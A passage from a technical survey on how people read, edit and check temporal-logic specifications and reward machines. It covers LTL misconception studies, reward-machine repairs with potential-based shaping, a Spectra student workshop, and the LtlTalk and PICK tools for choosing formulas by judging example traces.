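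The rise from 45% to 65% is not evidence of progress, because participants chose between three answers in 2023 and two in 2024. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, the two means are about 0.18 and 0.30. The remaining difference is hard to interpret because the 2024 experiment had another game, longer formulas (43 to 97 symbols) and different introductory material, and its analysis excluded people who gave up. In both experiments, though, people who had just learned the notation made far too many mistakes for anyone to rely on their approval of a specification.

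The bias towards "valid" is less certain. In the 2024 experiment, accuracy didn't depend significantly on whether the specification was valid. The bias may be specific to the first task, or the 2024 experiment may have been too small to detect it. Neither experiment tested how accurately people read reward code or reward machines, so the results don't show that temporal logic is harder to read than these alternatives.

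### What people misread

These scores don't show which parts of a formula cause trouble. Greenman and colleagues began their study of LTL after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic at a research talk and nobody else in the audience, which had some knowledge of LTL, noticed. They asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English, translate English sentences into LTL, and match traces against formulas. They used the wrong answers to build a catalogue of misconceptions. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended it to LTLf in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*.

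Some people misread F ("eventually") as referring to the first time something happens. Suppose an author wants the agent in the room with the locked door to pick up the key exactly once, and writes F(key ∧ X G ¬key), meaning that no other pick-up may follow the first. But F can refer to any later step, including the last pick-up. In the trace {key}, {}, {key}, {}, *key* is true at the third step and false from then on, so the formula accepts a run with two pick-ups. It would also accept fifty, so it doesn't stop the agent from picking up the key repeatedly. A correct version is ¬key U (key ∧ N G ¬key), where N is the weak next and the part before U rules out any earlier pick-up. Fourteen people made this mistake in the later study, including some who were attending a symposium on finite-trace temporal logics, and four of the researchers' answers in the 2022 study also contained it.

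Another common mistake is to read an "always" into a formula that has none. Suppose somebody repairs the delivery robot's charging rule and leaves low → X charge, without the G. With no temporal operator in front, the rule applies only at the first step, but it is easily misread as "whenever the battery is low, the robot charges at the next step". The trace {}, {low}, {} satisfies the formula because the battery isn't low at the first step, so the robot never has to charge. People also leave out the G when they write formulas, and this was the most frequent error in translations from English to LTL in the 2022 study.

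The catalogue has more than a dozen entries. Here are four others, with examples from the room and the delivery robot:

| Misconception | Formula | Mistaken reading | Trace that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak until | ¬door U key | The door stays shut until the agent picks up the key, if it ever does | {}, {} violates the formula |
| Exclusive until | low U charge | The battery must stop being low at the step where charging starts | {low}, {low, charge} satisfies it |
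| Spreading next | X X charge | The robot charges at the second and third steps | {}, {}, {charge} satisfies it |
| Trace length | key ∧ ¬X door | There is a second step, at which the door doesn't open | {key} satisfies it |

About half of the 57 students in one round of the 2022 study had the misconception about weak until, as did 9 of the 11 in a later round. Trace length matters only in LTLf, and it causes the delivery robot's trouble at the end of its shift.

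The two studies covered eight groups in all. These are the percentages of wrong answers:

| Group | Matching traces | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students (2022 study) | – | 23% | 47% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud (2022 study) | – | 24% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL (2022 study) | – | 15% | 28% |
| 22 students on a course using LTLf, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
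| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people from the LTLf symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners, after reading a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 beginners, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The numbers are best compared across a row, because the groups didn't all answer the same questions. The symposium participants did worse than the students, for instance, but they were filling in the survey at a conference with 15 minutes set aside for it, while the students had just had lectures and homework on the subject. Even so, experts who misdescribe one short formula in five will run into trouble with a real specification, which may contain dozens. If a reader misunderstood each formula with a probability of 16%, independently of the others, the chance of reading ten formulas correctly would be about 17%. (In practice the errors aren't independent. Someone with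 a misconception about "until" will get most of the untils wrong and may read everything else correctly.)

### Easier ways to read

In all eight groups, people made fewer mistakes translating formulas into English than writing them. This is encouraging for tools that propose a repair and ask a person to approve it, since approving requires reading a formula but not writing one. But the difference is probably smaller than it looks, because an English translation can hide a misconception that a wrong formula would expose. Greenman and colleagues point out that somebody can translate Red U Green as "Red is on until Green is on" without revealing whether they understand it. The 2022 study added questions about traces for this reason.

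Structure may also help. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, propose a hierarchical version of LTLf in which short formulas serve as propositions in a higher-level formula. In their example, robots must first move item *a* to its destination and then items *b* and *c* in either order. The ordinary formula is:

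F(pick_a ∧ F(place_a ∧ F(pick_b ∧ F place_b) ∧ F(pick_c ∧ F place_c)))

The hierarchical version has F(A ∧ F B ∧ F C) at the top. Below it, A is F(pick_a ∧ F place_a), and B and C have the same form for the other two items. The ordinary formula compiles to an automaton with 17 states and 102 transitions, while the four short ones compile to automata with 8 states and 18 transitions in total. Luo and Liu report that people in their user study understood complex tasks more easily in the hierarchical form.

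The hierarchical form can also be misread. A reader can't substitute the lower formulas into the upper one, because A counts as true only at the step where its task is complete. For example, a robot might pick up *b*, pick up *a*, put down *a*, put down *b*, and then move *c*. The ordinary formula rejects this run because the robot doesn't pick up *b* after *a* has arrived. The hierarchical formula accepts it because the robot may start on *b* early as long as it finishes *b* no earlier than *a*. Luo and Liu present the two as specifications of the same task. A reader could find the hierarchical one much easier and still be wrong about this run.

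Training is another option. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues turned the catalogue into a free online tutor. It generates a random formula, translates it into English, and asks the learner to pick the matching formula from several options. Each wrong option comes from a rule that imitates a misconception. For G(req → F deliver), dropping the G gives req → F deliver, and dropping the F gives G(req → deliver). A wrong choice suggests what the learner misunderstood, and the tutor shows a trace on which the chosen and correct formulas differ. It also asks about traces and steers later questions towards the learner's weak points. After at least five wrong answers, it explains the most likely misconception.

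By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. A missing or imagined "always" caused 29% of the wrong answers, so this error also occurs outside the original surveys. Prasad and colleagues describe how people used the tutor but don't report testing whether they read formulas better afterwards. The tutor also doesn't ask anyone to explain a formula in English or to judge whether it is right for a task. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiments found that judgment very hard.

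### When the failure is already known

Defenders of symbolic specifications can argue that the task in these experiments was unfairly hard. Participants had to consider every plan a formula allows, whereas someone correcting a specification starts with one run that went wrong. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that validation is particularly demanding for the reader.

The results for single traces support this reply up to a point. When matching traces to formulas, people who knew the logic had error rates of 2% to 8%, and beginners had error rates of 20% to 27%. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace questions from the 2022 study and found significantly more right answers than wrong ones, except in one student group's answers about traces that violate the formula. This exception again suggests that people are too ready to accept. But these formulas were much shorter than those in the capture-the-flag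 experiments, most of the readers had some training, and there were two possible answers instead of three. So judging one trace instead of all of them can explain only part of the gap in accuracy.

Given a known failure, software can replay the bad run and confirm that the formula accepts it. A person still has to choose an edit and check how the new formula treats every possible trace. Suppose the author of the faulty capture-the-flag formula sees blue walk to the flag and stay there, notices that blue was at home at step 0, and changes F[0,20] home to F[1,20] home. The new formula rejects the recorded run, but it still allows blue to wait at home for one step, then walk to the flag and stay there. To notice this, the author has to think of a losing plan that the formula allows, which most participants in 2023 failed to do.

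The plan is much easier to judge once somebody has pointed it out. A program can find it by comparing the two formulas, since the plan satisfies the one with F[1,20] home and violates the one that puts *home* after *flag*. The program can then ask the author whether blue should be allowed to do this. Siu and colleagues recommend similar experiments, in which readers choose between several specifications or see example runs next to a formula. Hurley and colleagues suggest using STL's robustness score to generate runs that only just satisfy a specification. PICK, a tool for choosing between candidate formulas, also relies on people's judgements of example traces.

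People who check their own formulas also have an advantage over the participants in these experiments, who were reading strangers' formulas about a game they had just learned. A formula's author knows the task and remembers what each clause was for, which helps with slips but not with misconceptions. Someone who believes that F stops at the first pick-up will find nothing wrong with F(key ∧ X G ¬key), however often they reread it. Seeing that the formula accepts a run with two pick-ups would reveal the mistake at once.

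## Editing reward machines and formulas by hand

An author who knows that a specification accepts a bad trace, or rejects a good one, can edit the specification by hand. The edit is often small, such as one new transition in a reward machine or one extra operator in a formula. The author has usually looked at only one trace, but the edit can change whether the specification accepts infinitely many others.

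### What each edit does to the accepted traces

A reward machine accepts a trace if the trace ends in the terminal state for success. The guard of an arrow is the condition under which the machine follows it. In the machine for the room with the locked door, the basic edits work like this:

| Edit | Example | Effect on the accepted traces |
|---|---|---|
| Add an arrow | From *holding key* to *box taken* on *box* | Adds {key}, {}, {box}, where the door was open from the start |
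| Redirect an arrow | A misdrawn *key* arrow now leads to *holding key* instead of *door open* | Removes {key}, {box} |
| Split a state | Two copies of *no key*, one for before the first pick-up and one for after a drop | None, until the copies get different arrows |
| Change a guard | *box ∧ ¬vase* instead of *box* on the last arrow | Removes {key}, {door}, {vase, box} |
| Change a reward | 0.1 instead of 0 for picking up the key | None, though the agent may now behave differently |

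Each of the first two edits can add or remove traces. A new arrow, for example, may remove a trace because it takes the machine out of a state where it would otherwise have waited.

Edits to formulas are more predictable. In this table, N is the weak next, and *open* is true while the office is open:

| Edit | Before | After | Effect on the accepted traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an ordering | F key ∧ F door | F key ∧ F door ∧ (¬door U key) | Removes those where the door opens before the agent has picked up the key |
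| Strengthen | fetch | fetch ∧ G ¬vase | Removes those where the vase breaks |
| Weaken | G(low → X charge) | G(low → N charge) | Adds those where the battery warning comes at the last step |
| Restrict scope | G(req → F deliver) | G(req ∧ open → F deliver) | Adds those where a request after hours goes unanswered |

Adding a clause to a whole formula with "and" can only remove traces, and adding one with "or" can only add them. Strengthening part of a formula strengthens the whole if that part is under an even number of negations, and weakens it if the number is odd. The left side of → counts as a negation, which is why adding *open* there made the delivery rule weaker. In STL, the effect of shortening a time interval depends on the operator. Shortening G[0,10] to G[0,5] weakens a rule, but shortening F[0,10] to F[0,5] strengthens it.

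The same correction can be much longer in one notation than in the other. Forbidding the agent to break the vase takes one clause in the formula, but the reward machine needs a new failure state, an arrow to it from each of the three states before success, and ¬vase in the guards of the three existing arrows, in case the vase breaks in the same step as another event. If the author forgets the arrow out of *door open*, the agent can still break the vase on its way to the box. (Software can avoid this by combining the original machine with a small one that tracks only whether the vase has broken.) However, the machine lets the author change the reward for each step of the task, while an LTL formula contains no reward values.

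### A key that the agent can drop

In a constructed example, the machine for the room now gives a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key, as encouragement, and 1 for taking the box. It has no arrow for dropping the key, so if the agent drops it, the machine stays in *holding key* and the bonus still comes only once. The best policy is still to fetch the box, but the agent may learn it more slowly, because after a drop the machine state no longer matches what the agent has to do next.

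The obvious repair is to add a proposition, *drop*, and a transition on it from *holding key* back to *no key*. The machine then no longer accepts {key}, {drop}, {door}, {box}, but this trace can't occur because the agent needs the key to unlock the door. The edit therefore doesn't change which of the possible traces the machine accepts.

The trouble is in the reward. Suppose the author lets the new arrow pay 0. The agent can now earn 0.1 at every second step by picking up the key and dropping it. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing so forever is worth

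0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03,

while fetching the box is worth at most 1.1. The repair has brought back the key-fidgeting bug of the original reward code.

A reward of −0.1 for dropping the key stops this loop. Its return is then 0.1 × (1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − …) = 0.1/1.99, or about 0.05, which is less than the agent earns by picking up the key once and standing still. Splitting the *no key* state in two also works. The drop arrow then leads to a new state, *key dropped*, where picking up the key earns 0, so the agent gets the bonus only once and isn't penalized for an accidental drop.

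Potential-based shaping is a general method for choosing such numbers. The author gives every machine state u a potential Φ(u). Each step from u to u′, including steps where the machine stays in the same state, then adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. Toro Icarte and colleagues rely on a 1999 proof by Ng and co-workers that these extra rewards never change which policies are optimal. This holds because the terms cancel along a run, leaving only the potentials of its first and last states.

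Suppose *holding key* and *door open* have a potential of 0.1/0.99, or about 0.101, and the other two states have 0. Picking up the key still earns a reward of 0.1, but dropping it gives −0.101. Taking the box earns 0.899 instead of 1, and every other step with the machine in *holding key* or *door open* gives about −0.001. By the end of the run, these reductions have cancelled the whole bonus.

| Repair | Pick up and drop forever | Pick up once and wait | Fetch the box (at most) |
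|---|---|---|---|
| Drop pays 0 | 5.03 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Drop pays −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Separate state *key dropped* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All the repairs except the first make fetching the box the best policy, but only shaping preserves the author's preferences exactly. Suppose there are two keys, one nearer the agent and one close to the door. With the nearer one, the agent has a key after 5 steps and the box after 30. With the other, it has a key after 20 steps and the box after 29. Without a bonus, the agent prefers the faster route to the box (0.747 against 0.740), but a bonus for the key that is never subtracted later makes it prefer the slower one (0.835 against 0.829). One wasted step hardly matters here, but a larger bonus would distort the choice more.

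Shaped rewards are harder to read, which matters if people are going to edit them. Toro Icarte and colleagues automatically compute potentials for a machine that gives a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office and ends the episode without reward if the agent breaks a decoration. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shaped machine gives 0.09 for every step of waiting before the agent has coffee, and 0.9 for breaking a decoration at that stage. The reward for breakage is correct, though it looks like a serious bug, because shaping raises the value of every policy by 0.9. Waiting forever is also worth 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. If someone "corrects" the reward for breakage to 0, breaking a decoration becomes worse than doing nothing, and if the delivery is risky enough, the agent will do better by never attempting it.

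### An ordering that takes two edits

In another constructed example, a hospital robot has to disinfect its wheels (a) before it enters a ward (b). The author writes F a ∧ F b, then watches the robot enter the ward and disinfect its wheels afterwards. The formula accepts this run because it requires both events but doesn't specify their order. The author changes it to F(a ∧ F b), which requires a at some step and b at that step or later, so it rejects the run.

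Some time later, the robot enters the ward, comes out, disinfects its wheels and goes back in. F(a ∧ F b) accepts this run because b occurs after a, and the formula doesn't restrict what happens before that a. The author has to add ¬b U a, which forbids the robot from entering the ward until it has disinfected its wheels.

| Trace | Intended verdict | F a ∧ F b | F(a ∧ F b) | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ (¬b U a) |
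|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b} | accept | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| {b}, {a} | reject | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| {b}, {a}, {b} | reject | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The final formula can be shortened to F b ∧ (¬b U a), which accepts exactly the same traces because ¬b U a already requires a to happen. Both formulas still accept {a, b}, where both events happen at the same step. If the author considers that a violation, ¬b U a should be changed to ¬b U (a ∧ ¬b).

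Specifications can have regression tests, which programmers use to rerun old failures after every change. The author saves each counterexample in a file with a verdict, and software replays the whole file through the automaton after each edit. If a colleague later deletes ¬b U a because it looks redundant, the test with {b}, {a}, {b} fails at once. The file also needs runs that the specification should accept, since a formula that rejects everything would pass tests made up only of bad runs.

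Storing the recordings as well as the traces is worthwhile, because old runs may need relabelling when the vocabulary changes. Suppose the file contains a run in which a vase broke, and the run was labelled before the vocabulary had a proposition for that. The stored trace is {key}, {door}, {}, {box}, with the verdict "reject". After somebody adds *vase* and the rule G ¬vase, the new formula accepts the stored trace, so the test fails even though the repair is right. Relabelling the recording adds *vase* to the trace, and the formula then rejects it as it should.

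Tests for a reward machine have to cover rewards too. The edit that let the agent drop the key without penalty would pass any test of accepted traces. To catch it, the test file needs a run in which the agent repeatedly picks up and drops the key, and must require that this run earn less than {key}, {door}, {box}. The run also has to be long enough. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loop overtakes the three-step success only at the thirteenth pick-up, so a run with only ten would miss the error. Adding up the rewards around every cycle of the machine is more reliable, because it would reveal the cycle that the drop arrow creates, which totals +0.1.

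### Corrections to generated reward machines

Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, found the missing drop arrow in a machine that a language model had written. In their system, one model generates a reward machine from a task description, along with Python code for the labelling function and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". The agent's input includes the current instruction, so a machine that stays in the wrong state gives it the wrong instruction. A second model criticizes the draft, and the first revises it over several rounds. In any round, a person can take the critic's place by typing a comment, which the generator receives along with all earlier drafts and criticisms.

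They list human involvement for seven environments or groups of tasks. People intervened in three:

- In a grid world where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up an object, the machine had no transition for dropping the key. A person pointed this out, the model added the transition, and the agent solved the task.
- In a corridor with several rooms and a hidden key, the machine gave too few rewards along the way. A person advised the model to define intermediate rewards and suggested crossing doors or entering new rooms as signs of progress.
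- In MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the rewards led the agent to grasp the object without moving it to its destination. A person rescaled the rewards and left the events as they were.

All three edits are of the kinds described above, and two were comments in plain English. The critic missed the dropped key even though the prompts that Creus Castanver and colleagues print for it already include instructions to look for missing edge cases and exploitable rewards.

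People can miss such problems too. Creus Castanver and colleagues prove that their rewards preserve the best policy under certain conditions, one of which is that no cycle in the machine has a positive total reward. They state that all their machines meet this condition, but the one they print for MetaWorld does not. It gives a reward of 0.20 when the gripper comes near the object and 0.40 when the gripper then grasps it, but subtracts only 0.40 when the gripper lets go and the machine returns to its initial state. Each round therefore adds 0.20. With a discount factor of 0.99 and three steps per round, repeating this forever would yield about 6.9, whereas the machine gives at most 2.9 for completing the task.

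In practice the loop may be too slow to be worth repeating. At ten steps per round, its value is only a little over 2. On most of the tasks, the agents also did better than agents trained with a reward only for success. Still, the positive cycle remained after a person had reviewed these numbers. Changing the reward for letting go to −0.60 removes the cycle. If grasping the object directly from the initial state also earns 0.60 instead of 0.40, every cycle sums to zero.

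Another printed machine, for mining a diamond in a game like Minecraft, assigns its rewards for stone, iron and diamond to arrows that don't exist. Taken literally, it would give a reward of 0.25 for wood and no other rewards. The agent did learn to mine diamonds, so this is probably a misprint. A program could easily detect either fault, which is an advantage of having the machine in a fixed format.

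The table of interventions gives little indication of how hard the corrections were. It doesn't record how long they took, how many comments each needed, how many people were involved or what they knew about reward machines, and there is no comparison with people correcting reward code for the same tasks. The table also lists no human interventions on 1,000 machines for XLand-MiniGrid, a large collection of small grid-world tasks, but this doesn't mean that the machines needed none. A language model, rather than a person, judged whether they were correct, and by its judgments smaller models produced fully correct machines less reliably than larger models did.

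### A semester of editing specifications

The record of people editing temporal specifications is much fuller. In *Using Reactive Synthesis* (2023), Ma’ayan and Maoz followed 20 computer science students through a 13-week university workshop. The students worked in pairs with Spectra, a language and set of tools that builds a controller from assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. They could program, and more than half worked as software engineers, but they had no training in formal methods. They wrote specifications for a robot that avoids obstacles, a patrolling robot, a vacuum cleaner and the traffic lights at a junction. Ma’ayan and Maoz analysed 599 versions of 88 specifications, along with 2,809 chat messages.

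Of the specifications the students saved, 12% were unrealizable, and about a tenth of the discussion concerned this problem. Several pairs found that one small change could make a working specification unrealizable. Single traces don't reveal this drawback of strengthening a specification. Each new guarantee removes some behaviour that the controller could have used, and eventually too little remains for any controller to satisfy the specification.

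One pair of students tried to repair the traffic-light specification by adding assumptions. The unrealizable core showed that if there was always fog, the controller couldn't guarantee that cars would eventually drive, so the students added the assumption that the fog keeps clearing, GF ¬fog. The specification was still unrealizable because there might always be road works, so they added GF ¬works. It remained unrealizable because fog and road works could alternate. Both assumptions hold in that case, but there is never a moment with neither fog nor road works. The assumption GF(¬fog ∧ ¬works) rules out this case.

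Each of these edits weakens the specification because assumptions are on the left of the implication. If the fog never lifts, the controller no longer has to let any car through. The tool can confirm that the new specification is realizable, but someone who knows the junction has to decide whether the assumption is reasonable.

Other specifications were realizable because the controller could force the environment to violate an assumption, after which the controller no longer had to meet its guarantees. One pair of students had assumed that an engine fault is gone whenever the robot is at its starting point. The environment sets the fault before the robot moves, so the robot could violate the assumption by going there during a fault. The students fixed this by having the fault clear one step later, changing G(origin → ¬fault) to G(origin → X ¬fault). Pairs often noticed such problems only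 after watching the controller for some time.

Spectra can check for both faults, but all the participants reported finding bugs in specifications that had passed the checks. For example, one pair had written some rules as assumptions when they should have been guarantees, and neither check flagged the mistake.

The debugging tools helped most when their output was small:

| Tool | Where it helped | Where it failed |
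|---|---|---|
| Unrealizable core | The conflict over fog and road works | A core of 14 statements, with each check taking at least half an hour |
| Counterstrategy | Some smaller conflicts | More than 200 states, which the students couldn't follow |
| Step-by-step execution with breakpoints | Trying out edge cases in small specifications | Specifications with many variables |
| Simulation in a randomly behaving environment | Every pair's main way of testing | Rare faults, which appeared once in many runs |

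When the tools failed, students greyed out parts of the specification and put them back one at a time to see which part caused the conflict. To deal with rare faults, one pair made unusual events more frequent in the simulation, and two other pairs scripted specific scenarios. Some repairs were guesswork. One pair had a construct that made their specification unrealizable. They replaced the construct with a counter and a Boolean variable, which removed the problem, and kept the change without knowing what had been wrong.

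The students disagreed about whether this was better than ordinary programming. One pair liked being able to express hundreds of lines of code in 20 or 30, but said that a poor choice of model could force them to start again almost from scratch, while in other languages they could usually find a quick fix. Their complaint counts against the idea that symbolic specifications are easy to correct, but it's one pair's opinion, and the workshop had no group that solved the same tasks in code.

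The study has other limits. Maoz's group develops Spectra, and the students got grades for the course. Ma'ayan and Maoz also left out two of the available techniques, including one for repairing unrealizable specifications, because they didn't think either was ready for users. The students were mostly debugging specifications that they were still writing, which is harder than fixing a single known fault in a finished specification.

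### Tools for making edits

*VeriPlan* (2025) is designed for people who want a language model to make plans for them. It has a rule translator, a "flexibility adjuster" and a model checker, and it sorts the user's temporal constraints into templates. Using templates instead of arbitrary formulas prevents some mistakes but also limits which rules the user can express. The user study had 12 participants, which is enough to find problems with an interface but too few to measure error rates well.

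Some edits are meant only to make the specification easier to read, without changing which traces it accepts. Shevrin and Maoz, whose work Chechik and colleagues summarize, tested 181 people on 59 Boolean formulas and found that removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most. They built an algorithm that rewrites formulas accordingly, and a second experiment with 57 people gave strong evidence that it improved comprehension. Like the guards in a reward machine, these formulas had no temporal operators. An author could run such a program on the guards after every few edits, since guards tend to accumulate exceptions.

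With specification sketching, which Daniel Neider presented at the same seminar, the author writes the parts of a formula they are sure of and leaves the rest blank. An algorithm then fills in the blanks so that the formula agrees with examples of good and bad behaviour. For the hospital robot, the author could write F b ∧ (?) and supply the three traces from the table. They would still have to check the result, because many formulas agree with the same three traces.

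Allison Sullivan suggested applying live programming, in which the editor shows the effects of a change as the author makes it. For a specification, this means showing how the old and new formulas differ. This would help with many slips, but not with the hospital robot example. After the change from F a ∧ F b to F(a ∧ F b), the editor could show that the new formula rejects {b}, {a}, which the old one accepted. It would not show {b}, {a}, {b}, because both formulas accept it. To show that trace, the editor would have to compare the new formula with one the author hasn't written yet.

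## Choosing between candidate formulas by judging example traces

The person who wrote the hospital robot's formula overlooked the trace {b}, {a}, {b}, in which the robot enters the ward, disinfects its wheels and enters again. A program can reveal such traces by generating several candidate formulas and searching for a distinguishing trace, one that some candidate accepts and another rejects. It shows this trace to the person, who decides whether the robot may behave that way. Either answer counts against at least one candidate. The person judges one run at a time and doesn't have to read formulas, which is useful because even experts make many mistakes when reading them.

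### Computing a distinguishing trace

For any formula A, let L(A) be the set of traces it accepts and ¬L(A) the set it rejects. Given two candidate formulas A and B, L(A) ∩ ¬L(B) contains the traces that A accepts and B rejects, and L(B) ∩ ¬L(A) contains those that B accepts and A rejects. If both sets are empty, the formulas are equivalent and no trace can distinguish them.

To find a trace that satisfies A but not B, the program turns each formula into a deterministic automaton, in which each input leads from the current state to exactly one next state. It swaps the accepting and non-accepting states of B's automaton to get an automaton for ¬L(B). It then combines this automaton with A's into a single automaton that runs both on the same trace, so each of its states is a pair of states, one from each automaton. A trace is in L(A) ∩ ¬L(B) if it ends in a pair whose states are both accepting,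 and a breadth-first search from the initial pair finds a shortest such trace.

Take A = F(a ∧ F b), the hospital author's second attempt, and B = F b ∧ (¬b U a), the correct formula. Suppose that the robot can't disinfect its wheels and enter the ward in the same step. Each state in this search is what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy:

| Trace so far | What remains of A | What remains of B | Next move |
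|---|---|---|---|
| none | F(a ∧ F b) | F b ∧ (¬b U a) | Try {a} and {b} |
| {a} | F b | F b | Stop, because the two can no longer differ |
| {b} | F(a ∧ F b) | false | Continue with {a} |
| {b}, {a} | F b | false | Continue with {b} |
| {b}, {a}, {b} | true | false | Return this trace |

The search returns the trace that the author missed. It can ignore empty steps because they don't change the state of either formula. The opposite set, L(B) ∩ ¬L(A), is empty because B is stricter than A.

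Without the assumption about simultaneous events, the search would return the shorter trace {b}, {a, b}. An author would struggle to judge it if the robot can't do both things at once. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) therefore uses a model of the environment to restrict the search to traces that can occur. Formulas that differ only on impossible traces then count as equivalent. For example, in a simulated taxi task, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually carry the passenger and then deliver them" agree on every feasible trace, because the taxi can't deliver anyone it hasn't picked up. The choice between them would matter if the environment changed.

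In the worst case, the number of pairs is doubly exponential in the size of the two formulas, but short traces usually suffice. Roy and Huang's program first tries up to 5,000 of the shortest traces, and most of its comparisons finish at this step.

### LtlTalk and the single demonstration

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) brought the method to robot tasks in LTL with LtlTalk, a tool for people who can't write formulas. The user types a command and demonstrates it once by steering a robot around a grid. LtlTalk generates negative examples from the demonstration by assuming that the user did no more than necessary. If the user moved the robot five steps and picked up an item, for example, stopping after three steps is a negative example. A solver then looks for small formulas that accept the demonstration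 and reject the negative examples, preferring those whose parts resemble the words of the command.

For the command "take one red item from (7,4)", four candidates fit the demonstration:

- Pick up one red item at (7,4).
- Pick up one item of any colour there.
- Pick up every red item there.
- Pass over a wet tile, then pick up every red item there.

LtlTalk shows a world with only a green triangle at (7,4), where the robot picks up the triangle. The user rejects this, which eliminates the second candidate. The next world has two red items, and the robot reaches them by a dry route and takes one. The user accepts this, which leaves only the first candidate. To keep such questions easy, the solver minimizes the length of the trace and the number of facts true in the initial world.

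Gavran and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten tasks with known target formulas, running it five times on each with five candidates per run. LtlTalk found the target in 38 of the 50 runs, after an average of 2.4 questions and 9.6 seconds of waiting. The target was the top-ranked candidate in only 15 runs, so the other 23 successes depended on the questions. In the 12 failed runs, the target wasn't among the candidates, so the questions couldn't help. Without the words of the command, LtlTalk found the target in only 9 runs. The tests didn't measure how well people answer the questions.

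Two tasks failed every time because their formulas were larger than the default size limit. One was "get one item from (1,2) and one from (3,1)". Even with a higher limit, LtlTalk returned a formula that requires the robot to visit (1,2) first. It is shorter than the correct formula and fits the demonstration, since a robot that collects both items has to start with one of them. Giving LtlTalk a second demonstration solved the problem.

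LtlTalk also turns each learned command into a general grammar rule. In a case study, a user who had taught it to bring one green circle from one place to another could then ask for every blue square in the kitchen to be brought to the bathroom. Users can also combine learned commands into larger tasks. Sorting items of four colours into the four corners of the grid needs a formula much too long for the solver to find, but the user can teach one delivery and join four such commands with "and". The rules sometimes generalize too far. For example, LtlTalk came to accept "bring three yellow red from kitchen to bathroom". A mistake in a learned rule can also affect every later command that uses it. To limit these errors, LtlTalk shows a ranked list of possible executions for each command, and the user's choices lower the ranking of bad rules.

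### Voting on candidates with PICK

PICK, which Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, present, uses the same kind of question to check the output of language models. The user describes in English what the formula should require. PICK can then obtain candidates in several ways:

- from different language models;
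- by sampling one model repeatedly;
- by altering the syntax of an existing formula;
- by applying known human misconceptions to a formula, such as leaving out a G.

About four candidate formulas is a good default. PICK merges equivalent formulas and shows the user two traces at a time, chosen to distinguish between the remaining candidates. The user can accept a trace, reject it or mark it as unsure.

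When the user accepts a trace, each candidate formula that accepts it gets an upvote and each that rejects it gets a downvote. When the user rejects a trace, each candidate that accepts it gets a downvote, but those that reject it get no vote. An answer of "unsure" adds no votes. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and a candidate needs at least one upvote to win.

In this constructed run, the author of the hospital robot's formula starts from three candidates. The last three columns give upvotes and downvotes, in that order:

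| Trace | Verdict | F a ∧ F b | F(a ∧ F b) | F b ∧ (¬b U a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {b}, {a} | reject | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| {b}, {a}, {b} | reject | 0, 2 (out) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| {a}, {b} | accept | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| {b}, {}, {a}, {b} | reject | 1, 3 | 1, 2 (out) | 1, 0 (wins) |

Without the requirement for an upvote, the third formula would win even if the author rejected every trace, because it is the strictest and rejects every trace on which the candidates disagree. A formula that no trace can satisfy would also win this way.

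PICK keeps counting votes for eliminated candidates because the user can change earlier verdicts, which may bring a candidate back. When two candidates differ on only one trace, a second downvote is impossible, so PICK lowers the elimination threshold to one.

The process may also end with no candidates. This can happen if the user misjudged a trace, the model didn't produce a correct formula, or the user doesn't have a consistent idea of what they want. PICK's output doesn't show which of these happened. The user can then reword the description, and PICK applies all the earlier verdicts to the new candidates.

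### The PICK studies

Prasad and colleagues tested the method with paid online participants who had programming experience. The studies for regular expressions (patterns that a string has to match) and access policies (rules about who may do what with which documents or machines) each had three groups of 50 people. The control group chose a candidate from a list or answered that none was correct. The other two groups judged examples with an earlier version of PICK, and only one of these groups could see the candidates. A candidate needed four upvotes to win, while PICK now requires one by default.

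| Problem | Control | Examples, candidates visible | Examples, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression: words with *b* in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Regular expression: times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Regular expression: dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Regular expression: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access policy: accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% |
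| Access policy: grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access policy: technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The percentages are the proportions of correct answers, and for the dates problem the correct answer was to eliminate every candidate. Both groups that judged examples did better than the control group on all seven problems. Eight of the 14 differences are significant at the 5% level, but Prasad and colleagues report no correction for multiple tests. With a strict (Bonferroni) correction, only the four differences on the word and date problems remain significant. Hiding the candidates made no significant difference.

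Experience with the notation did little to prevent mistakes. Thirteen people in the control group said they used regular expressions regularly, but none of them solved both the word problem and the dates problem. The most common mistake on the word problem was an expression that matches only words of even length, which is easy to miss without testing a word of odd length, such as one with three letters.

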